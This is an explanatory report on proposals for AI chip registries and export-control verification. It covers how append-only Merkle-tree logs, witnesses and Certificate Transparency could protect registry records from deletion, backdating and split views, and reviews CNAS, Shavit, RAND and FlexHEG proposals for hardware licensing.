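# Append-only logs in proposals for AI chip registries and location verification

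## What a chip registry is and how an append-only log protects it

An AI chip registry records the owner, user or location of individual AI chips. AI chips are the high-end processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. Since 2023, think tanks, researchers and US lawmakers have proposed several such registries. Some would be standalone databases, while others would result from rules that make companies check where their exported chips are, since each check creates a record of who holds which chip and where.

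An append-only log is a record whose keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove any without detection. The web has depended on such logs for about a decade to catch fraudulent website certificates. Whether a chip registry needs the same protection depends on who keeps it and who relies on it. A regulator has little reason to distrust a registry it keeps for its own use, but a court, legislature or foreign government that must rely on the same registry has more reason to distrust it.

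### Why governments want to know who has the chips

The most immediate reason for a chip registry is smuggling. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest published estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips have as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100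 chips, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

BIS looks for diverted chips in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. The chips are hard to follow because their designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it, as the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview. For example, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. A registry would identify each of the other 50,000 or so chips, although it would not show where they went.

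The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) has suggested that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Researchers at CSET have compared ways to check a chip's location after export. IAPS, another think tank, argues in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a central registry would make such checks more useful to regulators.

Besides helping to detect smuggling, a registry could help governments enforce rules on AI training. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips. A government that wanted to license or cap such training, or a group of governments that agreed on a common limit, would need to know who has the chips to tell whether anyone was breaking the rule.

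### How a registry can go wrong after someone makes an entry

The custodian of a registry is whoever holds it and can change it. In an ordinary database, anyone with sufficient access can rewrite a row without leaving evidence outside the database. Most databases keep a history of changes, but the custodian usually controls the history too.

Suppose a registry lists a server in Malaysia under a reseller's name, and investigators then find the server in Shenzhen. A bribed official could delete the entry to remove the link to the reseller. If the reseller had missed the deadline for reporting a sale, it could persuade the custodian to add a backdated report. The custodian could also keep two versions of the registry and show one to a court and the other to a foreign government. This is called a split view, and it is the hardest of the three to detect because each reader sees a complete, consistent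 record.

Even if the custodian is honest, a hacker or a single employee can do the same damage. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya raises the possibility that an insider at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could help smugglers by editing its production records.

### Hashes, trees and roots

Append-only logs rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and any change to the data gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into a 32-byte hash. Its designers meant to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash.

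A custodian could hash the whole registry at once and publish the result, but then anyone who wanted to check one entry would need all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The custodian hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes again until one hash is left. That last one is the root hash, and it commits the custodian to every entry beneath it and to their order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it exactly. Write H for the hash function, ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, and MTH for the Merkle tree hash of a list. For a single entry d,

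MTH({d}) = H(0x00 ‖ d),

and for a list of n > 1 entries, with k the largest power of two smaller than n,

MTH(D) = H(0x01 ‖ MTH(first k entries) ‖ MTH(remaining n − k entries)).

The leading byte, 0 for an entry and 1 for a pair, stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

With a toy hash, the procedure can be worked by hand. Four chips are numbered 1 to 4, and each owner also has a number. The hash of an entry is the last three digits of 371 × chip + 593 × owner, and the hash of a pair is the last three digits of 31 × left + 17 × right. Chip 3 belongs to owner 52, so the hash of its entry is 949, the last three digits of 1,113 + 30,836 = 31,949. Now suppose someone changes the owner of chip 3 from 52 to 34.

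| Hash of | Original record | Chip 3 under owner 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, owner 21 | 824 | 824 |
| Chip 2, owner 34 | 904 | 904 |
| Chip 3 | 949 | 275 |
| Chip 4, owner 75 | 959 | 959 |
| Chips 1 and 2 | 912 | 912 |
| Chips 3 and 4 | 722 | 828 |
| All four (the root) | 546 | 348 |

The change alters the values up one side of the tree and turns the root from 546 into 348. Anyone who wrote down 546 beforehand can see that the record has changed. Deleting chip 2's entry would also be detectable, because the remaining three entries have the root 290.

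The toy hash is easy to cheat because it has only a thousand possible values. A custodian who changes the owner of chip 3 to 34 can restore the root to 546 by also changing the owner of chip 4 from 75 to 49. With SHA-256, a forger would have to search through too many possibilities to succeed, and the security of the whole construction depends on this.

### Proofs that a reader can check

Suppose the owner of chip 3 kept the root 546 and wants to know whether the entry is still in the log. The custodian sends two hashes, 959 for chip 4 and 912 for the first pair. The owner hashes the entry for chip 3 to get 949, combines it with 959 to get 722, and combines 912 with 722 to get 546. This matches the root the owner kept, so the entry is in the log. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof. Because the proof contains only hashes, the owner can check the entry without receiving the rest of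 the registry.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, which is 2 to the power of 20, needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, while the full list of entry hashes would take up about 34 million bytes.

An inclusion proof covers one log at one moment. The root changes as the log grows, so a reader who holds an old root needs a consistency proof, which shows that the custodian only added entries. If the custodian adds chip 5 under owner 12, with the hash 971, the new root is 433, from 31 × 546 + 17 × 971 = 33,433. A reader who holds 546 needs only the number 971 to repeat that sum and confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If the custodian had also altered chip 3, the new root would be 295, and with a real hash function no proof could connect it to 546.

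The proof is a little longer when the old log did not fill a complete tree. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof has four hashes. Two of them rebuild the old root, and the other two extend the calculation to the new root. For a log of n entries, the number of hashes in a consistency proof is at most log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. That is 21 hashes for the log of 1,048,576 entries.

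Consistency proofs also make backdating detectable. A custodian can write any date inside an entry, but the entry has to go at the end of the log. If an entry is dated January but is missing from the log whose root the custodian published in February, the reader knows that someone added it later.

### Split views and witnesses

None of these calculations can detect a split view, in which the custodian shows different readers different logs. A custodian can keep two trees, give the root 546 to one reader and 348 to another, and supply each with valid proofs for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show clients inconsistent views, so their specification treats each log as a trusted third party and leaves the remedy to other mechanisms. Readers can catch the custodian only by comparing roots, but the readers of a chip registry may be strangers or rivals and may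 not do so.

A witness is an independent party that compares roots for readers and keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the custodian presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the old root and the new one, and signs the new root if the proof is valid. Readers accept only roots with a witness's signature. A witness doesn't need access to the entries, so a registry with confidential contents can have witnesses too.

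How much this protects depends on how many signatures readers require. If there are three witnesses and readers accept any two signatures, one corrupt witness can sustain a split view by signing both versions, while each of the two honest witnesses signs the only version it sees. If readers require all three signatures, the custodian has to corrupt all three witnesses, but any one witness can then stop the log by going offline. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, a split view needs at least 2k − n corrupt witnesses, so the requirement gives no protection against split views unless k is more than half of n.

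### Certificate Transparency

The existing model for an append-only chip registry is Certificate Transparency, the public system of logs that records website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank or an email service, it uses a certificate to check that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and for a long time browsers trusted whatever certificates these companies issued.

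A 2011 breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed the danger. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, an intruder entered the company's network in June and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and believed by the end of the month that the breach was contained. But an attacker used a rogue certificate for google.com for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, before someone published the certificate on 28 August.

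The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not tell whether there were more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar had kept those logs on the eight servers that issued the certificates, and the intruder controlled all of them. Nobody could rely any longer on any certificate from the affected systems, including the genuine ones. A chip registry that keeps its only history of changes on its own servers would have the same weakness.

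Google opened the first Certificate Transparency log in March 2013, and the certificate authority DigiCert opened the first outside Google that September, according to the timeline on the Certificate Transparency website. Certificate authorities submit certificates to a log, and anyone else may do so too. The log's operator returns a signed receipt, which commits it to adding the certificate within a set time. Browsers reject certificates that lack these receipts. An attacker who obtains a rogue certificate must therefore either log it, where the website's owner can find it, or hold a certificate that browsers will not accept.

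Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and look for certificates that should not exist. SSLMate, which sells a monitoring service, keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents, as its owner reports on the blog agwa. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a search service, counts 127.4 billion entries and 30.1 billion certificates, with 84 active logs and 115 archived or read-only ones. Even if one tree held all those entries, an inclusion proof would take only 37 hashes, so size would not be an obstacle for a registry of a few million chips.

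The rules have become stricter. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, the latest change came on 15 June 2026, when Google began to require certificate authorities to log every website certificate before issuing it. DigiCert (2026) had announced that it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, from the start of that month.

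Browsers require receipts from more than one log because a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate. A corrupt operator, or a thief with the operator's signing key, could issue a receipt and never add the certificate, or add it to a version of the log that nobody else sees. If receipts must come from two operators, an attacker has to compromise both. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for one that lasts longer, and at least two of the receipts must come from different operators. Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, describes similar rules for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

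Accidents are a second reason to have more than one log. On the night of 8 August 2026, the log Tuscolo2026h2 rejected most submissions for half an hour after a surge of traffic exposed bad tuning and a software bug (Valsorda, 2026, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*). It lost nothing it had accepted, but if it had been the only log, certificate authorities would have had to wait.

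Finding enough independent log operators took years. Google at first required every certificate to appear in at least one of its own logs, because few others existed. Ristić (2022) reports in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that Google dropped this requirement in April 2022, a year after Chrome began auditing the receipts. New operators must now state that they are organisationally independent of existing ones. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google also tests whether each log is append-only and "consistent from every point of view", and it can remove a log from Chrome's list at any time and for any reason. Mozilla recognises the logs on the same list. Google therefore holds a good deal of power even in this multi-party design, which works partly because Google enforces it.

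The system is also starting to use witnesses. In a newer design called Merkle Tree Certificates, a certificate authority issues a certificate by adding it to its own log, and other parties countersign the log. Some of these cosigners may also keep a full copy of the log, according to TrustFabric, a project building software for this purpose. Apple has adopted a policy that requires three cosignatures for these certificates, according to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026).

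A recent attack illustrates what the logs achieve. In the autumn of 2026, attackers took over the registries for the .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa) domains and used them to obtain certificates for several Google sites and for other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no reason to think that the certificate authorities did anything wrong. They had checked the domain records, but the attackers had changed them. The logs did not prevent the attack, but they made the certificates public, and Google searched the logs to find and block the ones that affected other organisations.

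### Unaltered entries and true ones

The certificates in that attack were fraudulent, and the logs preserved them unaltered. A chip registry's log would have the same limit. People could use it to check that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true or that the registry includes every chip.

Smugglers have already targeted this weak point. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. No court has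 yet tested these allegations. However, Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee about a similar trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers that had already left. If an inspector had recorded the dummies' serial numbers in an append-only log, the log would have permanently kept a false entry and exposed any later attempt to change it.

It is even harder to ensure that every chip is registered. Websites have to log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but a chip works just as well without a registry entry unless it is built to require one.

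The usual way to find false or missing entries in a registry is to compare it with a record that someone else keeps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an example from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, and it was visible because the two governments had counted separately. An append-only log cannot provide a second count, but it can stop either side from later revising its figures to hide a gap.

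### Five questions for every proposal

Proposals for chip registries differ widely in purpose and detail, and few start from the problem of tampering. Asking the same five questions about each one lets us compare them.

1. **Who writes the entries?** It may be the manufacturer, the exporter, the owner, an inspector or the chip itself, and some of these have more reason to lie than others.
2. **Who holds copies?** A copy in a second office of the same agency protects against fire. Protection against the agency requires a copy, or at least the root hashes, in independent hands.
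3. **Would anyone notice a change or a deletion?** This covers backdated entries and split views too, and the answer should name the person who would notice and the evidence that person would have.
4. **Who may check?** Chip locations and customer lists are commercially sensitive, so hardly anyone proposes to publish them. Inclusion proofs and witnesses allow some checking without publication, provided that the rules give someone the right to ask.
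5. **How does the custodian correct errors?** Serial numbers contain typing mistakes and companies change their names. In an append-only log the custodian adds a correction that refers to the faulty entry and leaves both in place. In an ordinary database the custodian overwrites the mistake, and an honest correction then looks the same as a dishonest one.

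## Early proposals for a registry of AI chip owners

A few papers and online posts developed the idea of a registry of AI chip owners in 2023 and 2024. Some proposed it as a way to check how companies and countries train AI models, and others as a way to catch smugglers. Both groups raised the concern that owners would lie to the registry, but few considered what would happen if someone changed the registry afterwards.

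### Why checks on AI training need a list of owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check compliance with agreed rules on training large AI models. A Verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, checks a Prover, a company or country that owns AI chips. At random moments, software built into each chip copies part of the model in the chip's memory and keeps a hash of the copy. An inspector who later examines the chip can demand the copy that matches the hash and a record of the training that produced it.

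Nobody could examine every chip, so the Verifier would pick chips at random. In each monitoring period of M days, the number to inspect is at least

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fM)))] × M / T.

*p* is the chance of catching a forbidden training run. The run exceeds the limit by *H* arithmetic operations and lasts *T* days. Each chip performs *a* operations a day and saves an average of *f* copies a day, and the Prover owns *C* chips. The run needs at least *H*/*aT* chips, so *H*/*aTC* is the minimum share of the Prover's chips that took part. The factor 1 − e^(−*fM*) is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the period.

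Suppose a run exceeds its limit by 9.9 × 10^24 operations, about as many as 314 Nvidia H100 chips perform in a year. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, and the Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If the Prover has 100,000 chips, the Verifier must inspect 771 of them a year. Shavit estimates that monitoring for runs of about this size worldwide, with ten million faster chips in use, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

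The calculation works only if the Verifier knows which chips the Prover owns. A Prover with a secret stockpile could train on those chips and offer only the others for inspection. In the example, 314 secret chips would be enough to do this, and the chance of detection would fall from 90 per cent to zero. Shavit therefore adds a "chip owner directory".

The proposed directory of chip owners would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count each plant's output and follow the chips through cutting and packaging. If a chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its ID to that owner, and someone would have to update the entry whenever the chip changed hands or broke. Older chips would be harder to register because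 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, and governments might never find them all.

Shavit suggests that "an international consortium of governments" do this work on behalf of the Verifiers, much as the IAEA does for its members. The directory should be "trusted by all potential Verifiers and Provers", but Shavit doesn't explain how the consortium would earn that trust. If the United States and China both relied on the directory, neither could detect a split view.

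Random inspections would also test the directory. An inspector would check that a chip's serial number matches the one the Verifier asked for, which would catch an owner who had secretly sold the chip. However, a sample from the directory can't include a chip whose entry someone has deleted. Comparing the directory's total with the factory counts could reveal that an entry is missing, and Shavit also suggests inspecting data centres that Verifiers find by other means. Neither check would show who deleted the entry or when.

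Elsewhere in the paper, Shavit guards against this kind of rewriting by having Provers hand over hashes of their training records before they know how the Verifier will test them. They therefore cannot invent more convenient records later. The directory has no such protection. This looks like an unfinished part of the design rather than a decision to trust the consortium, since Shavit presents the paper as a high-level design with open problems.

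### Random inspections and deleted entries

Seven months later, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, recommended a "centralized registry of chip ownership" for exported chips to address a more immediate problem, chip smuggling. BIS could not easily tell that a chip had been diverted because it had no reliable record of where the chip was meant to be. Exporters would supply the first entries as a condition of their licences, and owners would have to report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed.

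Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip IDs at random from the registry and ask the owners to prove that they still had the chips. To save money, owners could post the chips to a nearby US government office, with a deadline too short to bring them back from China or Russia. Officials would check each chip's ID, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. The inspections would disrupt data centres little, since CNAS estimates that they already replace about 100 of every 2,000 chips each year because of failures, and the inspections would add one more.

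The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. If smugglers have taken N of the S registered chips, one random inspection misses them with probability 1 − N/S, and n inspections all miss them with probability (1 − N/S)^n. For a chance p of finding at least one, BIS needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

In 2023, CNAS put the number of exported controlled chips at one million. Fist and Grunewald wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, roughly enough for a large training cluster, which would take 229 inspections. Repeating these every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which they round up to 500, or one chip in 2,000. If the registry held ten million chips, the missing 10,000 would be a tenth as large a share of the total, and BIS would need about 5,000 inspections a year.

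This assumes that the smuggled chips are still in the registry. If smugglers take 10,000 chips out of a million and bribe someone at BIS to delete the entries for some of them, the chance that 229 inspections find a missing chip falls with each entry deleted.

| Entries deleted | Smuggled chips still listed | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 68% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 21% |
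| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

The accomplice could also mark the chips as destroyed, which would take them out of the draw. Or the accomplice could wait until BIS asked for a chip that the owner no longer had, and then add a backdated report of its loss. BIS would keep the registry, draw the sample and judge the results, so nobody outside the agency would have evidence of any of this.

Fist and Grunewald discuss tampering with chips but not altered registry entries. They estimate that the full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year, mostly for staff, and they don't list the registry as a separate item. Leaving out altered entries is understandable in a plan for BIS's own investigations, but they also want BIS to act against owners who fail an inspection, for example by temporarily cutting them off from US exports. An owner who had properly reported a sale might then have to prove it by disputing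 the only copy of the registry, which the agency accusing them would hold.

### Leaks, privacy and corrupt policymakers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposed an international registry, citing work by Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to "a ledger, which could then be audited". Auditors would look for diverted chips and establish who was liable. Sastry and colleagues don't say who would keep the ledger, or whether anyone would audit the keeper. Later treaty proposals name a keeper. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) assigns a similar registry to an "international technical oversight body", and inspectors would compare its entries with factory and customs records.

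A manufacturer might also leave some of its chips off the ledger. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips". They think this is unlikely because so few companies can make advanced chips, but they suggest that regulators could detect it with instruments on the production line or by looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Because these checks look for chips that were never recorded, they would not reveal an entry that someone removed after the chip left the factory.

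Unlike Shavit and CNAS, Sastry and colleagues openly ask, "How could corrupt or oppressive policymakers misuse this information?", and they want an answer before anyone sets up a registry. They also worry about leaks. Records of who uses computing power can expose private activity, and leaked details of the location and capacity of data centres, which cloud companies say little about, could help competitors or attackers. Collecting such data in one place may create "concentrated repositories of information that are attractive to bad actors". Discussing a related proposal for companies to report their large training runs, they add that an employee who moved from the regulator to a competing firm could carry valuable secrets. Their remedies include covering only the chips meant for AI supercomputers and using technology that protects privacy.

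All of these dangers come from people who read the ledger. A corrupt official or a hacker who can read it may also be able to rewrite it, a possibility Sastry and colleagues don't consider in their registry proposal. The simplest way to make a leak less likely is to keep fewer copies of the ledger, but an alteration is easier to detect when there are more. Having witnesses sign only the root hash would avoid most of this tradeoff.

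### A job for BIS, if it has the money

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined how the US government could set up a registry by itself. Under its proposal, BIS would set up the registry, manufacturers would register new chips, and owners would report transfers.

Initial sales look easy to track. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would need only two or three companies to cooperate. Later sales are harder to track because many of them take place between foreign companies. Cheng suggests that BIS expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad. A foreign company that sold a chip to a company in another foreign country would have to report the sale to the US government or risk losing access to American suppliers. Cheng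 expects US allies to object to this as overreach and surveillance.

The other obstacle is money. Convergence Analysis describes BIS as "severely underfunded" and doubts that it could enforce the policy without more resources. The president could order BIS to create the registry, but extra funding would normally have to come from Congress, and Cheng did not expect Congress to act soon. CNAS had been more hopeful in 2023, when Fist and Grunewald thought BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million, with its existing staff doing the inspections. The views differ partly because a pilot requires a list and a few hundred inspections, while under Cheng's policy BIS would have to make companies around the world report their sales.

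The published summary of Cheng's report doesn't mention altered or deleted entries. The doubts about BIS concern its ability to collect the information, and nothing suggests that Cheng considered whether BIS would be a reliable custodian and decided that it would. But an agency that cannot afford to enforce reporting may also have little to spend on keeping intruders out of its database. And allies who already feared American overreach would have to trust BIS's account of what the registry had contained on a given date.

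### A public register

*OHGOOD*, a proposal posted on online forums in 2024, gives the most detail on how a registry would work day to day. The name stands for Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. An "international non-profit body" would record when companies make, sell, rent out or destroy chips, and it would normally receive reports of sales and rentals within a week.

The author wants the register to be "trusted or at least mostly verifiable", which allows for users who don't trust its keeper. When an owner sells a chip, the buyer has to confirm the sale, so that a smuggler can't claim to have sold it to someone who never received it. Ideally, both sides check the details before the register changes. Two companies would then know what the entry should contain, and either could object if it later differed.

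The register would also be public by default, so governments, researchers and competitors could download it regularly and compare versions. This would make it risky for the non-profit to change an old entry or keep showing different versions to different people. But *OHGOOD* does not make anyone responsible for keeping old versions. It also expects governments to object to publishing the locations of secure sites, and suggests delaying or withholding some details to protect chips from thieves, which would leave outsiders less to check.

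A third feature is a deposit on each new chip. The author suggests 5 per cent of the price, which the owner would get back in five annual payments if the registration was in order. For a $40,000 chip, each payment would be $400. As a side effect, an honest owner would notice if its entry disappeared, because the payments would stop. A smuggler who had arranged the deletion would give up the deposit, which is small compared with the value of the chip.

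*OHGOOD* contains no rule against changing or deleting old entries. It argues for including borderline chips at first because it is "easy to later remove chips from the register" if they turn out not to qualify. The non-profit could also remove chips for worse reasons. The post describes, but does not adopt, the system used under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which each member state keeps its own register of nuclear material and shares the data with the IAEA, so two parties hold the information. Under the post's proposal, only the non-profit would keep the AI chip register, and the public would oversee it.

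### From a registry to a notification rule

By 2025, Fist and Grunewald thought smuggling had become a much bigger problem. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), their median estimate was that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They recommended a "leaner version" of their registry, which BIS could introduce without new money or legal powers.

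Under the draft regulation, anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips in three months to or from a foreign company or location would have to notify BIS. The regulation covers changes of location as well as ownership. The previous owner would email BIS a spreadsheet by the end of the following month, giving each chip's serial number, new owner and address, and whether anyone had declared it lost. BIS would set up "a database to collect, store, and use the reported information".

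The record now included chip locations but no longer covered small transfers, so a network of shell companies could avoid it if each company moved fewer than 100 chips. BIS would still keep the record, and CNAS again did not address altered entries. The draft regulation calls the serial number the "most tamper-resistant unique identifier" on the device. A serial number that is hard to remove helps an inspector match a chip to its entry, but it doesn't prevent someone from altering the entry.

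An accidental advantage of reporting by email is that the previous owner keeps a copy and could produce it if BIS lost or changed the report. This works only if the previous owner wants the truth known. The buyer has no right to see the report and, unlike under OHGOOD, doesn't have to confirm the transfer.

Fist and Grunewald also lost confidence in inspections by hand, because smugglers had found it easy to fool inspectors. Their 2023 formula suggests that the number of inspections was not the difficulty, since BIS would need only 164 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of 140,000 smuggled chips among ten million. CNAS now recommended that chips prove their location by exchanging timed messages with trusted servers. A bill with a similar aim, the Chip Security Act, had reached Congress a month earlier.

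In their CNAS report, Fist and Grunewald also suggest that chip designers such as Nvidia keep "a running list of chips and whom they have been sold to", and investigate and tell BIS when a notable batch goes missing. Nvidia's list would overlap with BIS's own, so anyone who compared the two could find an entry that one side had altered. The report doesn't propose such a comparison. BIS would hear about the missing batches but would not routinely see the rest of Nvidia's list.

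## Chips with built-in security controls

A registry depends on people to report which chips they hold, and officials must either believe them or send an inspector. Some researchers want the chip to supply part of the evidence. They propose "governable" chips, with a small secure processor that can prove the chip's identity, certify how the owner uses it and disable the chip if the owner has no permission. These functions all depend on digital signatures. Whoever holds the signing keys has much the same power as a registry's custodian, because they decide which rules the chips will accept and may keep the only list of what they have signed.

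### The security module and its keys

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a "hardened security module" for every high-end data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. Many of the parts already exist. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

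The module identifies the chip with a private device key, a secret number that should never leave the hardware. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each chip generate its own key pair and that outsiders receive the public key before the chip reports any measurements. The result is a kind of registry, a list of the public keys of genuine chips. Someone could pass off an ordinary computer as an AI chip by adding a false key to the list, or make a real chip look fake by deleting its key.

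With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each version with its private key, and the chip checks the signature before running the firmware. With rollback protection, the chip also stores a version number and rejects older firmware, so the chip's owner cannot go back to a version with known flaws.

An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. CNAS compares it to the keys that unlock commercial software. The manufacturer "(or a regulator)" would renew it periodically and could refuse if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules. The licence provider therefore has to know who is supposed to have each chip, so CNAS expects governable chips to need ownership tracking and some inspections.

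### Renewing an operating licence

RAND, an American research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024, the same month as the CNAS report. CNAS wanted a security module on all high-end chips, while the subtitle of RAND's report presents its mechanisms as a way to exempt some chips from export controls. Gabriel Kulp, the RAND report's lead author, also worked on the later paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes both of RAND's ideas.

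One of these controls is the "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. This makes it hard for an owner to join many groups into a supercomputer. The manufacturer decides which chips belong to each group in advance, so little needs to be signed later, but nobody has yet worked out how to securely authorise a replacement when a chip fails.

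RAND's other idea, offline licensing, requires a new signature at every renewal. A meter on the chip measures use, for example in clock cycles or watt-hours, and the chip slows down or stops when it reaches the licensed amount. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has a chip with device number 7041 and a licence for 1.2 × 10^16 clock cycles, which is about three months of constant use at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A renewal would go roughly as follows.

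1. The allowance runs low, and the owner asks the licence provider for a new licence.
2. The provider looks up who is supposed to have chip 7041 and decides whether to renew.
3. The provider writes a licence that contains the device number, the new allowance and a licence number, and signs it with its private key. The licence number goes up by one with each licence for that owner.
4. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection.
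5. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can modify. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used. The owner therefore cannot use a licence twice or share it among several chips.
6. The chip saves the new licence number and resets its meter.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the contents of the licence and the chip's checks but leave the provider's procedures open, so the first two steps are only the most likely arrangement. On that assumption, one renewal creates or uses these records:

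| Record | Who holds it | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Request for renewal | Owner and provider | Either, by comparing copies |
| Entry naming the chip's owner | Provider or regulator | Probably nobody outside |
| List of licences issued | Provider | Probably nobody outside |
| Signed licence | Owner, and probably provider | Anyone with the provider's public key |
| Last licence number and meter reading | The chip | An inspector who examined the chip |

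The signed licence is the best evidence of the five. If the provider later deletes its own entry, an owner who kept the licence can still prove that the provider approved chip 7041 for another three months.

It is much harder to prove that the provider did not sign something. An employee of the provider could sell licences to a smuggler and leave them off the list. The smuggled chips would accept these licences because the signatures are genuine. The licence numbers would not reveal the fraud either, since each chip stores only its own last number and the employee can give the same number to two chips. Similarly, DigiNotar's investigators could not tell how many rogue certificates the intruder had issued.

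Renewing a licence also doesn't verify where the chip is. A front company in Malaysia could request the licence and email it to the chip's user in Shenzhen, unless the provider required a location check.

### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would extend the idea from licences to many other rules about how people use a chip. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can access all the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could certify, for instance, that a company trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If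 someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its private key, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Whoever signs the chip's firmware sets the rules it contains. Owners might prefer to keep an old version, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip stop working unless its owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the series, proposes operating licences for the same purpose, each stating the oldest firmware version that the chip may run.

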